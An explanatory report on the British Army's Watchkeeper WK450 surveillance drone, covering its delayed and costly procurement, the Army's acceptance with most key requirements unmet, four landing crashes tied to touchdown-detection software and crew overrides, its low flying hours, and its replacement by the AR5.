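# The Watchkeeper drone programme: procurement, crashes and withdrawal from service

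## What Watchkeeper is and how the Army came to buy it

Watchkeeper WK450 is an unarmed surveillance drone that the British Army uses to find and watch targets for commanders on the ground. The UK Ministry of Defence ordered 54 of the aircraft in 2005 from Thales UK, the British arm of the French defence group Thales, which based the design on the Hermes 450, a drone from the Israeli company Elbit Systems. The Ministry planned to have a first usable capability in 2010 and the full one in 2013, but did not declare them until 2014 and 2018, after several crashes. The Army has never flown Watchkeeper as much as it intended. As of December 2026, the Ministry is due to withdraw the fleet in March 2027.

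### The aircraft and its ground station

The Defence Safety Authority, the Ministry's safety regulator and accident investigator, described Watchkeeper in one of its crash inquiries, *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018). The aircraft is 6.5 metres long, has a wingspan of just under 11 metres and weighs at most 500 kilograms. A rotary engine at the back drives a propeller that pushes it forward. The wheels do not retract. They have no brakes, so on landing a hook on the aircraft catches a cable across the runway.

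Watchkeeper has room for two sensors. The front bay holds a radar that can either produce a still image of the ground or pick out moving vehicles. The rear bay holds a turret with daylight and infrared cameras and a laser pointer. One version of the turret adds a laser that marks a target and measures the distance to it, so that artillery, jets or Apache helicopters can hit what Watchkeeper has found.

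A pilot, a payload operator and a commander send commands to the aircraft from the ground control station, a 20-foot air-conditioned container. A computer in the container first checks whether each flight command would keep the aircraft clear of the terrain, inside permitted airspace and within gliding distance of an emergency landing place. The command then travels by radio to the Vehicle Management System Computer, or flight computer, on board, which accepts only valid commands and has software to keep the aircraft inside set flight limits. Only the flight computer can move the ailerons, flaps, tail surfaces and throttle, so a crew who see something going wrong can send a different command but cannot work the controls directly. The flight computer has two sides, A and B, with B as the backup. If the radio link fails and does not come back, it flies the aircraft to an emergency recovery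 location by itself.

Take-off and landing are automatic too. A radar unit and a beacon stand at accurately surveyed points beside the runway, and a second beacon is on the aircraft. Together they measure the aircraft's position in three dimensions, which the ground control station relays to the flight computer by radio. A separate GPS-based system can also measure the position, and during a landing the flight computer uses whichever system is more accurate.

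### What it added to the Hermes 450

The Army wanted Watchkeeper to replace Phoenix, a British-built drone that often failed to return from missions and flew its last one in Iraq in 2006. Watchkeeper was still far from ready, so the Ministry leased nine Hermes 450s from Elbit for use in Iraq and Afghanistan, at a cost of £206m over seven years, according to *Watchkeepers*, a 2015 investigation by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

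Watchkeeper's main advantage over the leased Hermes 450 was a second sensor. The Hermes 450 could carry one kind of sensor pod at a time, and the Army's had only cameras. Watchkeeper also carries radar, which works through cloud. It has stronger landing gear for rough airstrips, and the later build, Equipment Standard 2, added a system for shedding ice from the wings and tail. Watchkeeper still depends on a radio link with a range of about 140 kilometres, so its ground station has to be fairly close to whatever the aircraft is watching, whereas the Royal Air Force can fly its Reaper drones by satellite from thousands of miles away.

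By 2015 there was already disagreement over whether those gains justified a new development programme. Colonel Richard Kemp, who led British troops in Afghanistan in 2003, told the Bureau that the Ministry should be much more willing to buy proven equipment off the shelf. *The UK Has Spent Nearly 15 Years Developing Watchkeeper Drones* (Trevithick, 2018) reports that the Hermes 450s leased as a stopgap flew more than 86,000 hours in Iraq and Afghanistan, which gives his view some support. However, they had crashed eight times in Afghanistan by 2013.

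### Who builds it and who bought it

Thales UK is the prime contractor and the design organisation, so it is responsible for Watchkeeper's design and for certifying that it is airworthy. Elbit designed the aircraft itself. Under Thales, Cubic supplied the data links, Marshall supplied the ground shelters and vehicles, UAV Engines supplied the engine, and Altran did the safety work.

The Ministry made British manufacture a condition of the competition, so Elbit and Thales set up a joint company in Leicester, UAV Tactical Systems (U-TacS), to bring the technology to the UK and build and maintain the aircraft. Elbit held 51% and Thales 49% until January 2026, when Elbit bought Thales's share. U-TacS also provided crews and maintenance staff for test flights at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth.

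The government's buyer is Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), which buys and supports most of the armed forces' equipment. The Ministry formed DE&S by merging two older organisations in April 2007, nearly two years after placing the Watchkeeper order, and DE&S took over the contract.

### Thirteen years from contract to full capability

The programme began in 2000 with an assessment phase that cost £65m, £13m over budget. In July 2004 the Ministry chose the Thales and Elbit bid over one from America's Northrop Grumman, and signed the contract in August 2005. *Watchdog reports continuing problems with Protector and Watchkeeper drone programmes* (2020), a summary of official project data by the campaign group Drone Wars, gives 2007 as the first proposed date for entering service. But the 2005 business case set dates of 2010 for initial operating capability and 2013 for full operating capability,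 as Quin (2022) confirmed in *Watchkeeper WK450*, a minister's written answer to Parliament.

In 2008 the Ministry was still telling MPs that the project would finish early and under budget. The first UK flight, planned for the end of 2009, took place on 14 April 2010, two months before the Army was supposed to have a usable system. The programme then missed a revised date of 2012. On 28 February 2014 the Army received its initial release to service, the document that allows the military to fly an aircraft type within set limits. Royal Artillery soldiers began flying Watchkeeper from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire, and the Ministry declared initial operating capability that November.

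The Defence Safety Authority put the delay down partly to software certification and partly to faults in the technical publications and training courseware, which the programme had to correct. Certifying the software was demanding because it flies the aircraft. The inquiry panel recorded that the flight control software carried the second-highest of four safety integrity levels. For Equipment Standard 2, assessors were also checking it against a civil aviation standard, at the level for software whose failure would be hazardous. Meeting such standards takes evidence of how engineers wrote and tested the code, as well as flights in which it works properly. The manuals mattered because a crew who can only send commands rely almost entirely on the manual and the screen to know what the aircraft will do next.

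A Thales spokesman told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that Britain had tightened its rules on aircraft safety and certification during the programme, which lengthened the delays, and that Watchkeeper was the first drone of its type to go through the new regime. This explanation has some merit. The Ministry overhauled its air safety system after the Haddon-Cave inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft. The inquiry reported in 2009, in the middle of Watchkeeper's development. But tighter rules were not the only cause of the delays. In 2011 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found technical problems in the core software on which all the mission functions depended. Official data summarised by Drone Wars also list a shortage of qualified people, both in DE&S and in industry.

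Two crashes in early 2017 then delayed the last stage. The Ministry grounded the fleet for some months, and the programme missed a full-capability milestone. In January 2018 Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the Ministry's most senior civil servant, wrote to explain the delay to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending. Trevithick quotes his argument that Watchkeeper's ability to meet operational needs in the meantime had "mitigated" any harm to value for money. That April a minister also told Parliament that the drones "could still be deployed on operations", according to The Register's *We 'could' send troubled Watchkeeper drones to war, insists UK minister* (2018). Trevithick pointed out that the Army would have needed a special emergency clearance to send them.

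Full operating capability was declared on 30 November 2018, five years late. Full release to service followed in April 2019.

### What it cost

The various cost figures for Watchkeeper measure different things. The most detailed are in *Written evidence submitted by Mr David C*, which the former official sent to the House of Commons Defence Committee for its 2023 inquiry into DE&S. He managed the Watchkeeper capability in service at the Joint Helicopter Command from July 2020 to July 2022, and compiled the costs in November 2021 to answer a parliamentary question.

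| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About £700m | The agreement with Thales in 2005 | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| £909m | The contract for development, manufacture and initial support | David C |
| £1.173bn | All spending to 31 October 2021: the £909m, plus £249m for support in service and £14m for a simulator | David C |
| £1.35bn | Spending to June 2023, including upgrades to the airfields at Aberporth and Boscombe Down | James Cartlidge, defence minister |
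| £2.457bn | Estimate for the whole life of the system, past and future, as of November 2021 | David C |

The £700m and £909m figures are the closest to like-for-like, since the 2005 contract also covered development, manufacture and initial support. The rise is £209m, or about 30%, without adjusting for inflation or for work added later. This is consistent with the 2020 project data, in which Watchkeeper was more than £200m over its original budget.

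Other comparisons between the cost figures are misleading. In 2015 the Bureau compared a new official estimate of £1.2bn with the £800m that ministers had announced ten years earlier, which was made up of £700m for Thales and £100m for the government's own capital costs. The Ministry said the comparison was wrong, and it had some grounds, because the £1.2bn also included the assessment phase and the cost of deploying to Afghanistan. The whole-life estimate of £2.457bn dates from a time when the Army planned to keep Watchkeeper until 2042. David C expected the system to need about £225m of work to last until 2033, because its hardware was ageing and it ran on Windows XP, and roughly £200m more to last until 2042. Watchkeeper is now due to be withdrawn in March 2027, so the Ministry should avoid spending much of the £2.457bn.

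### What the Army accepted in 2018

The Army set out what it wanted from Watchkeeper in 265 user requirements and marked 11 of them as key. A further 1,910 system requirements restated these in technical terms. Thales had to show DE&S that the system complied, and DE&S had to show the same to the Army.

According to David C, the Army declared full operating capability having accepted only one of the 11 key user requirements in full and two in part. It had not accepted the other eight. The requirement it accepted in full was to send imagery to at least eight headquarters at once, across two separate theatres of operations. It accepted in part the requirement to identify all five stationary tanks in an area of four square kilometres within half an hour of receiving the task, because the equipment had limitations. It also accepted in part the requirement to work around the world in a range of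 climates, because the evidence was insufficient.

The eight requirements Watchkeeper failed included some that are basic to a surveillance drone. It was supposed to have at least a 95% chance of detecting all of five stationary tanks in four square kilometres of open ground within eight minutes, and to fix the position of a stationary target to within 10 metres. It was also supposed to work around the clock for at least 14 days, with the system available 85% of the time. The Army had not accepted that it met any of these requirements.

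David C presents the table as the position on 30 November 2018, but according to his footnote, it comes from a draft acceptance document from October 2017, 13 months before the declaration. Some entries could have improved in between, but not by much, because he also reports that ten of the 11 key requirements remained undelivered in September 2021.

The programme had made more progress on the lower-level requirements. David C puts the share achieved at 40% in November 2018. By September 2021 the Army had fully accepted 908 of the 1,910, or 48%, and partly accepted another 505. It had not accepted 90, and 78 needed more evidence. The programme had deleted 158 and traded away 171, so the system never had to meet about one requirement in six. Thales was still running a trials unit at West Wales Airport to work through the outstanding requirements.

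David C wrote that he could not explain why the Ministry had accepted Watchkeeper in this state. Part of the answer is in his own definition of the November 2018 milestone, "FOC 2". It required one artillery battery, at 90 days' notice, able to support a long-running stabilisation operation in a "limited spectrum" of environmental conditions, which is much less than the 11 key requirements. Even so, he doubted that the regiment flying Watchkeeper could deliver 15% of FOC 2. The Army had also accepted the system knowing that it lacked a full set of deployable support equipment, so it could operate only from well-established bases without special arrangements.

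The National Audit Office's *Defence capabilities* (2020) found that the Ministry's guidance allowed it to declare a milestone reached when equipment had not met the criteria or testing was incomplete. In the eight programmes examined, the most common justification for such an exception was that progress was "good enough". Exceptions were supposed to come with a dated plan for fixing the shortfalls, but most did not. The report used Watchkeeper as its example of a system that had formally reached full operating capability with significant issues outstanding.

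Ministry officials defended the practice two months later, in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). An MP, Peter Grant, suggested that the Ministry moved the goalposts when a project was about to miss a target. Air Marshal Richard Knighton, then responsible for military capability at the Ministry's head office, conceded that this was "not an unreasonable" description if looked at cold. He argued that somebody has to judge whether the equipment as a whole is useful enough to hand over, and that troops gain more from an imperfect system now than from a complete one years later. He said Watchkeeper had its full release to service, needed no other clearance and was available for operations. Asked whether it was value for money, Lovegrove replied only that the Ministry kept it, like everything else, under constant review.

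Knighton's argument is reasonable for equipment that works and lacks a few extras. It is harder to apply to a surveillance drone that had not passed its test for detecting tanks. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, the government's projects watchdog, was more positive about the programme than David C was. By 2020, Drone Wars reported, it had raised its rating to "amber-green", meaning that successful delivery appeared probable. But it was assessing a programme whose budget and timetable the Ministry had already reset, and late software still left the aircraft without its radar function for tracking ships.

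### The manager's case against DE&S

David C blamed DE&S alone for all this. His evidence is, as he says, one official's personal view, and he took up his post 20 months after the acceptance he criticises. He did see at first hand how DE&S ran the support contracts afterwards, and his evidence on that is specific.

David C's first complaint is that Thales had no competition. It supplied the system, the logistics and, through U-TacS, much of the maintenance. (He writes as if Thales owned U-TacS, though Elbit held the majority.) In his view, an unreliable aircraft brought Thales more work. He cites the £225m of mid-life work, which he regarded as payment for meeting a specification that Thales should have met the first time. Some dependence on one supplier is hard to avoid once a single company holds the design and certifies its airworthiness, but the customer need not accept whatever price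 that company quotes. He accuses DE&S of not pressing for reasonable prices.

He also accuses DE&S of caring more about getting a contract signed than about what was in it. His example is a maintenance contract with U-TacS that covered work only in the UK and came up for renewal when Watchkeeper was flying only in Cyprus. When he pointed this out, the contract manager told him it was too difficult to rewrite the terms that year. Eight maintenance staff therefore could not deploy, and the Army shipped broken equipment to Britain for repair and back, which he estimates cost hundreds of thousands of pounds extra. The amendment that eventually fixed the problem cost close to £50,000.

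DE&S also had two Watchkeeper teams, one still completing the original purchase and the other, formed after the 2018 declaration, looking after the aircraft in service. By his account, the in-service team refused to take responsibility for low flying rates and poor logistics, and blamed the purchasing team for handing over a bad system. The two-team arrangement resulted directly from the Army's early acceptance of the drone, which was officially finished but still under development, and it allowed each team to blame the other. He adds that the in-service team was constantly short of people, which agrees with the official project data.

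Neither Thales nor DE&S seems to have answered these charges in public. The MPs who received them only partly supported David C's view. In *It is broke — and it's time to fix it* (2023), the Defence Committee called British defence procurement "broken" and criticised its very poor accountability. Its case studies were the Ajax armoured vehicle, the Type 26 frigate and the Wedgetail radar aircraft, so it was judging the system rather than Watchkeeper in particular. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the journalist Dominic Nicholls also described how difficult it is to hold a sole supplier to account, and wanted a way to "hurt them without putting them out of business". The committee disagreed with David C about who was responsible. It wrote that to look at DE&S alone would be "unjust to that organisation", because the armed forces kept adding to their requirements, budgets did not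 match plans, and the officials in charge of programmes had too little power over them.

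## Crashes during landing

Four Watchkeeper accidents between 2014 and 2020 happened during landing. The flight computers on WK031 and WK006 registered a touchdown while the aircraft were still in the air, and pitched their noses into the runway. WK050's computer failed to register an actual touchdown, and WK044 had an electrical failure. Crew actions also contributed to three of the accidents. The crews of WK031 and WK006 had switched on Master Override, which stops the computer from abandoning a landing, and WK050's pilot cut the engine while the aircraft was climbing away safely.

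### How an automatic landing works

Once the crew have sent the command to land, the flight computer does the rest. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) describes the sequence:

1. The landing phase begins at the Connect Point, the last waypoint on the route home. The aircraft lowers its flaps, slows from about 65 to 55 knots and switches on two laser altimeters, which measure its height above the ground. It then joins a path that slopes down to the runway at three degrees.
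2. On final approach, which starts at least 1,200 metres from touchdown, the computer uses the ground radar or GPS to keep the aircraft on this path, and abandons the landing if the aircraft strays too far from it.
3. Closer in, at the "underrun" point, the computer uses the laser altimeters to correct any error in the GPS height.
4. Seven metres above the runway, the aircraft halves its angle of descent and lines up its nose with the runway.
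5. At one metre, the computer opens a short time window in which it tests for contact with the ground.
6. After registering contact, the computer moves the tail surfaces to push the nose down, so that the nose wheel grips the runway and can steer. It sets the engine to idle, and the aircraft rolls until its hook catches the arrestor cable.

If the computer abandons the landing before the final roll, it applies take-off power and flies the aircraft to a go-around point, from which the crew can order another attempt.

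Watchkeeper's software detects contact with the ground from the aircraft's motion. A prototype had a switch on the main wheels, as the Hermes 450 did, but Thales removed it because some of those switches had failed and the company expected rough airstrips to damage more. On landing, the main wheels hit the runway with an upward jolt, and then the nose drops as the front wheel comes down. The computer measures the jolt in metres per second squared and subtracts the pitch rate in degrees per second, which is negative when the nose is dropping. If the result stays above 7 for a tenth of a second, the computer registers a "ground touch". It then checks for a bounce. If it finds one, it waits for another, much smaller jolt of about one metre per second squared before setting the aircraft's status to "on ground".

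A sharp drop of the nose can satisfy this test without any jolt. At a pitch rate of minus 12 degrees per second, for example, the result is 8 even if the jolt measure is minus 4. This would not matter much if the test ran only in the last metre of the descent, so it is important that the computer opens the window at the right height.

### What Master Override does

The inquiry lists 20 conditions that make the computer abandon a landing automatically. The crew can individually override 12 of them, for example when they know a sensor is unreliable, but not the other eight. One of those eight is a timeout, which aborts the landing if the aircraft has not reached its final roll within about 2.8 seconds of the window opening.

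Master Override cancels all 20 at once, and from then on only the crew can abort. With the override on, the touchdown test normally still begins at one metre, but if the computer finds a fault in the laser altimeters or a disagreement between them after the underrun point, it ignores both and begins the test at 20 metres. The designers chose the greater height to allow for errors in GPS. In March 2015, after the first crash, Thales advised using Master Override where going around again might put people at greater risk.

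### WK031, West Wales Airport, 16 October 2014

The crew of WK031 were civilians from U-TacS, including two experienced former RAF pilots, according to UAS Vision. They were flying partly to convert crew to the type and partly to keep up their qualifications. They decided to return after 90 minutes because thunderstorms were forecast. According to FlightGlobal's account of the official inquiry, they worried about how the laser altimeters would perform over a wet runway, since a discrepancy in height would trigger an automatic abort. They first overrode only that abort condition, then selected Master Override.

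They did so because a go-around might have taken the aircraft into the storm. But with Master Override on and the altimeters misreading, the computer began testing for touchdown at 20 metres instead of one. A gust then moved the aircraft sharply enough to pass the test. The computer pushed the nose down as if the wheels were on the runway, and witnesses saw the aircraft dive from 10 to 15 feet.

The ground station showed WK031 as landed. The crew learned of the crash from a call on the tower's radio frequency and tried to cut the engine, which had no effect. The aircraft had flown for only about 13 hours and was beyond repair.

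The inquiry did not hold the crew responsible for the crash, according to International Business Times' *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*. The inquiry found that they were not fully aware of the weather, but also that the manufacturer had provided too little information about the override. It made 26 recommendations, including changes to the airport's approach routes.

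### Why the software stayed the same

The Ministry did not publish *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) until 12 August 2016, nine months after the second crash. But in February 2015, before that crash, the Military Aviation Authority, the Ministry's aviation regulator, had issued safety advice from the WK031 panel about the flight computer's software.

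The DE&S team responsible for Watchkeeper treated that advice as a matter of capability, not safety, according to comments on the WK006 inquiry by Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority. The team reasoned that an aircraft with this fault would probably crash on the runway, where it was unlikely to hurt anyone, and that the same weather was unlikely to recur. Garwood accepted that the risk to life was probably low but called the judgement "unusual".

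Thales suggested several changes, none of them simple, including modifying the altimeters, altering or removing the touchdown test when Master Override was on, and fitting a physical switch to the wheels after all. The work stalled, with DE&S waiting for the WK031 inquiry to report and Thales waiting for instructions from DE&S. Meanwhile, the Army had started flying from Boscombe Down again in March 2015.

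### WK006, Boscombe Down, 2 November 2015

WK006 had a Royal Artillery crew of three. The captain was an instructor who had flown Watchkeeper in Afghanistan but had only 92 hours of live flying on the type. The pilot and payload operator had fewer than 50 hours each and were on their first flight since finishing their conversion course.

When the aircraft took off shortly after 11am, visibility was 150 metres and fog hid the sky. The captain saw this as a good chance to show the other two what the radar could do through cloud. The weather was forecast to improve but did not. By the time they tried to land, the cloud base was below 100 feet. The ground radar used for landing was out of order, so the aircraft had to rely on GPS.

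The crew made three attempts:

| Attempt | What the flight computer registered near the Connect Point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First, 15:38 | Height below one metre, but no touchdown | Timeout, automatic abort |
| Second, 15:42 | Height below one metre, a touchdown and a bounce | Timeout, automatic abort |
| Third, 15:49, with Master Override | Height below one metre, a touchdown, a bounce and then "on ground" | No abort; crash 62 seconds after the Connect Point |

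On all three attempts, the lasers reflected off cloud just below the aircraft. On the third, the altimeters read 34 and 94 centimetres when WK006 was 362 feet up. The computer did not compare these readings with the height from GPS or air pressure, and opened the touchdown window. The aircraft was slightly above its three-degree path, so it pitched down sharply to join the path, and this movement passed the test. About two seconds later, at 325 feet, the computer set the status to "on ground".

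WK006 then continued its approach for almost a minute with nothing visibly wrong. At the underrun point, the computer detected that the altimeters were unreliable and stopped using them, but it did not cancel the "on ground" status that their readings had made possible. When the aircraft came down to seven metres, the computer went straight to the next step for an aircraft on the runway and pushed the nose down. WK006 hit the ground at an angle of 35 degrees, just over 100 metres short of its touchdown point. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) valued the aircraft at £1m.

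The inquiry named three direct causes: cloud at the Connect Point, the use of laser altimeter readings there, and flawed software logic. It listed Master Override as a contributory factor and found that the crew had selected it too early. They still had hours of fuel and could have waited for the weather to improve or asked for more advice. The captain said he had felt pressure to land within the crew's permitted hours, but about three of those hours remained. He had discussed the decision with the authorising officer, a U-TacS contractor who had no specific training for that role on Watchkeeper.

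The crew knew about the WK031 crash but only part of its lesson. Garwood thought that experience of that crash had influenced their decision, along with weak supervision and a poor understanding of the system. The manuals had too little information about the landing phase for the crew to work out what the two aborts meant. Both crashes involved a fault in the software, which nobody had changed. But WK031 had met a gust in the last 20 metres, while this crash began with cloud more than 300 feet up, so even a thorough briefing on WK031 might not have been enough.

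The panel's main recommendation was to change the software so that it could not register a touchdown in flight. It also called for a review of every circumstance in which a false touchdown could occur, a full description of the landing logic for crews, and proper training for authorising officers. The panel considered that flying Watchkeeper carried an "undefined safety risk" until that review was done.

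### The "all-weather" claim

Watchkeeper's electronic manual described it as an all-weather aircraft. Garwood wrote that this was "not true" and had probably led crews to expect too much of it. The release to service set no limits on cloud or visibility for landing, so the WK006 crew did not break any weather rules by taking off. Garwood called the instructions available to the crew "woefully inadequate".

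Since 2013 Thales had restricted its own flying at West Wales Airport when there was cloud at the Connect Point. Garwood noted that the restriction was unrelated to the fault in the landing logic, but nobody had told the Army crews at Boscombe Down or the Ministry's airworthiness authority about it. Had the Army applied the same restriction, WK006 might not have taken off that day.

Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’* reported that both the Army and Thales had said Watchkeeper was capable of all-weather operation. That claim is reasonable for the radar, which worked through the cloud on WK006's last flight, but it was wrong for the landing system. The altimeters' manufacturer, Noptel, stated an effective range of up to 50 metres, and the Connect Point was about 110 metres up. From there the altimeters were unlikely to measure the true height, but they could pick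 up a reflection from cloud. The panel concluded that it was unreasonable to design an all-weather system that used such readings to start the touchdown test, and recommended removing "all-weather" from the manuals and training material. Garwood limited his criticism to automatic landing and had "no doubt" that the technical faults could be fixed.

### WK050, near West Wales Airport, 13 June 2018

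WK050 crashed on a test flight. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135*, a user-written entry, lists the operator as 47th Regiment Royal Artillery. The following year, after a freedom of information request, the Ministry of Defence (2019) released its investigation report, with redactions to protect relations with allies and a contractor's commercial interests.

This time the software made the opposite error. According to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019), WK050 landed beyond its planned touchdown point and its computer failed to register that it was on the ground. Near the end of the runway, the computer abandoned the landing and powered up the engine, and the aircraft began to climb away. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres. The aircraft glided across a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres beyond where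 it should have landed.

The investigators concluded that if the crew had not taken control, WK050 would have completed its go-around and the crew could then have ordered another approach. (Forces News omits the "not" from "had the crew not taken control", but the sentence makes sense only with it.) A go-around is a normal response to a missed touchdown, whereas cutting the engine at 12 metres left the aircraft little height to glide anywhere safe. Thales said in 2019 that it had already dealt with "the vast majority" of the recommendations.

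### WK044, RAF Akrotiri, October 2020

WK044 was flying from RAF Akrotiri in Cyprus when it had a power failure in its avionics and lost its radio link with the ground station. Its nose-wheel steering failed as it attempted an automatic landing. It is unclear whether the power failure also caused the steering to fail.

### Software, crew commands and hardware

The WK006 crash shows most clearly how much Master Override mattered. The same kind of false altimeter reading occurred on all three approaches, and on the first two the timeout triggered a harmless go-around. The software fault was dangerous on the third because the crew had switched that protection off. In the WK031 crash, Master Override removed the automatic aborts and let the touchdown test start too high. WK050's crew cut the engine during a go-around, which defeated a protection without an override.

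Hardware faults explain much less of the first three accidents. WK006's ground radar was not working, but the aircraft's height reading was accurate to within a metre when the nose went down, and the inquiry found that the laser altimeters were serviceable. WK031 crashed in much the same way with its landing radar working. Only the WK044 accident began with a hardware failure.

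## How little Watchkeeper flew, and how it is being replaced

The Ministry of Defence bought Watchkeeper because it expected to need up to 6,000 hours of drone surveillance a year. The Army flew it for 407 hours in the 2021/22 financial year. Ministers announced its retirement in November 2024, and in September 2026 the Ministry signed a contract to replace it with the AR5, made by the Portuguese company Tekever.

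### Hours flown

Most of what is known about Watchkeeper's flying comes from David C, the former capability manager. He counted 804 flying hours, excluding test flights, from November 2018, when full operating capability was declared, to November 2021. More than 90% of those hours were practice, with 612 spent on pilot training at RAF Akrotiri in Cyprus and 121 on exercises in the UK. Watchkeeper flew 70 hours on operations in the UK and none on operations overseas.

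David C says Watchkeeper flew 1,191 hours in the four years to November 2022, though the two parts he gives (804 and 371) add up to 1,175. He compares this with an expected 18,000 hours and concludes that Watchkeeper delivered 6.6% of what the Ministry wanted. But 18,000 hours is three years' flying at 6,000 a year. The four-year figure would be 24,000 hours, of which Watchkeeper flew about 5%.

The Army planned far fewer than 6,000 hours for those years, and it missed its own targets too. From April 2019 to October 2021 it planned 2,608 hours and flew 886, about a third. (The 886 hours are more than the 804 David C gives for a longer period, probably because they include test flights.) A November 2021 plan set a target of 4,000 hours a year by 2027. By March 2023 the programme had missed every target in that plan, and David C did not expect Watchkeeper to exceed 1,500 hours a year this decade.

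### Why each hour cost £88,400

DE&S paid for Watchkeeper's support through a five-year contract worth £158.3m, or about £86,700 a day, however much the aircraft flew. Between April 2019 and October 2021 this support cost £78.4m. David C divided that by 886 flying hours to estimate a support cost of roughly £88,400 per hour flown.

The hourly and daily costs are so close because the whole fleet averaged just under one flying hour a day. If the Army had flown 6,000 hours a year, the same contract would have cost about £5,300 an hour.

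David C estimated that Watchkeeper should cost about £8,000 an hour to operate, and attributed the entire difference between that and £88,400 to "inefficiency and waste". The calculation shows only that the Ministry was spreading fixed costs over very few flying hours. More flying would have lowered the hourly figure without saving any money. The £88,400 also excludes what the Ministry paid to develop and buy the aircraft.

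### Why it flew so little

Watchkeeper's release to service restricted flights over populated areas, in congested airspace and in poor weather, which ruled out most training in Britain. The crashes led to tighter limits and long groundings. David C's figures include 191 hours of exercises and operations in the UK, so his statement that Watchkeeper "cannot fly in UK airspace" is too strong.

The Army therefore moved its pilot training to Akrotiri, the Ministry's busiest airfield outside the UK. Watchkeeper had low priority and could not fly while other aircraft were in the airspace. Its crews got a six-hour window on Monday to Thursday nights, so they could never practise keeping the aircraft up for the 16 hours it was supposed to manage.

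Each training flight needed two pilots and an instructor. By 2022, 47th Regiment Royal Artillery, the only unit that flies Watchkeeper, had trained fewer than 20 pilots. It had never flown two aircraft at the same time, or more than two sorties from one place in a day. Yet the milestone declared in 2018 required a battery that could support three task lines, the Army's term for separate surveillance missions. With so few pilots and so little flying, the regiment could not show that Watchkeeper worked as intended, and David C says the Ministry did not trust the aircraft as a result. This probably weakened the case for more time at Akrotiri. In 2022 the Army began using another flying location, in the United States.

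Spares and maintenance staff were also in short supply. The Army kept only 13 of its 54 aircraft in active use. The Ministry had originally planned to operate 30 and hold 24 in reserve to cover losses (Molinelli, 2026, *The UK MoD signals it will directly award Tekever for Project CORVUS*), so the active fleet was a little under half its planned size.

### Afghanistan and the English Channel

Watchkeeper flew for about 145 hours in Afghanistan in 2014. David C gives 144 hours from 27 sorties over two months, though other accounts differ on the number of sorties. He is almost certainly mistaken in naming the aircraft as the Hermes 450 and adding in a footnote that Watchkeeper did not take part. The Hermes 450s were used so heavily that they would have flown 144 hours in less than a week. The defence publication Janes records that Watchkeeper served briefly at the end of the war, and the captain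 of WK006 had flown it in Afghanistan.

The Army praised Watchkeeper's radar, but the deployment was too short to show whether the whole system could keep up a steady rate of flying.

In late 2020 the Army sent four Watchkeepers to help prevent migrant crossings of the English Channel, under Operation Deveran. They flew 22 sorties in three months, totalling 70 hours. That averages about three-quarters of an hour per day for all four aircraft combined, so they could have watched the Channel only occasionally.

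### How many aircraft are left

In his March 2023 evidence, David C listed seven of the 54 aircraft as missing or too badly damaged to be worth repairing. Thales had another on loan for development work. Thirteen of the remaining 46 were in active use, 30 were in storage and three were for trials at West Wales Airport. According to Janes, the number in use had fallen to 11 by November 2024.

Sources count seven or eight Watchkeeper losses. Eight aircraft had left the Ministry's fleet by the time David C gave evidence, but that includes the one on loan. Janes counted seven reported or acknowledged losses in November 2024. Any eighth loss must have either happened later or not been acknowledged by then.

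### Retirement announced, then postponed

In 2021 the Army still planned to modernise Watchkeeper. Ripley reported in *UK Watchkeeper TUAV mid-life extension to come on line in 2026* that the work had passed its first approvals and would be complete in 2027. David C says he and his colleagues had expected the 2021 defence review to cancel Watchkeeper and were shocked when it did not.

The defence secretary, John Healey, announced on 20 November 2024 that Watchkeeper would retire "from March 2025". In *Defence Programmes Developments*, a written statement to Parliament, Healey (2024) said this was because drone technology had advanced so quickly, especially during the war in Ukraine. He promised that the Army would switch rapidly to something more modern. The budget was another reason. Healey was also retiring ships and helicopters, and expected the whole package to save up to £150m over two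 years and £500m over five.

Healey told MPs that Watchkeeper was "a 14-year-old army drone which technology has overtaken", the UK Defence Journal reported. He was counting from its first British flight, four years before the Army received it. His point about the technology is still fair, since the design was older than its time in service. But in his written statement he did not mention the crashes, flight restrictions or low flying hours, which had made Watchkeeper poor value well before the war in Ukraine.

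The Army had no replacement ready, and Watchkeeper was still flying after March 2025. According to The Aviationist's *Watchkeeper Withdrawal Now Scheduled for March 2027* (2025), a maintenance contract issued in April 2025 gave a new withdrawal date of March 2026 and allowed for an extension. On 13 October 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the date was now March 2027.

The reported £95.7m cost of the delay also comes from Parliament. In a written answer of 26 February, *Watchkeeper WK450: Decommissioning*, Pollard (2026) put the expected cost of the two additional years at £95,659,000 and said they would allow time to deliver the replacement. That is nearly two-thirds of the £150m Healey had hoped to save over two years from all the retirements, though he gave no separate figure for Watchkeeper. George Allison of the UK Defence Journal reported a larger figure of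 £115.9m, but this is the whole Watchkeeper budget from the November 2024 announcement to March 2027, so it includes the last months before the original retirement date.

Elbit bought Thales's stake in U-TacS in January 2026, during this extension and 14 months before the planned end of service. Pollard has ruled out giving the aircraft to Ukraine. According to Allison, Pollard said the government had concentrated on more cost-effective drones with comparable capability.

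### Project Corvus and the AR5

The Army calls its replacement programme Project Corvus. Janes reported in 2025 that the initial requirement was for two task lines, each providing 24 hours of surveillance, with five years of support. The Ministry had a "stretch target" of fielding a first deployable version during 2025, but FlightGlobal pointed out that the Ministry's own timetable did not allow for a contract before May 2026.

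*Project Corvus*, the tender notice that Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S) published in July 2025, estimated the contract's value at £130m, or £156m with VAT. DE&S, which has since become the National Armaments Director Group, invited 18 companies to bid. Eight bid by the February 2026 deadline, but none met the mandatory requirements. The buyers then used a provision of the Procurement Act 2023 that lets them award a contract directly when a competition produces no suitable bid. They said "operational reasons" made a second competition impossible. Watchkeeper's approaching retirement was probably one of those reasons.

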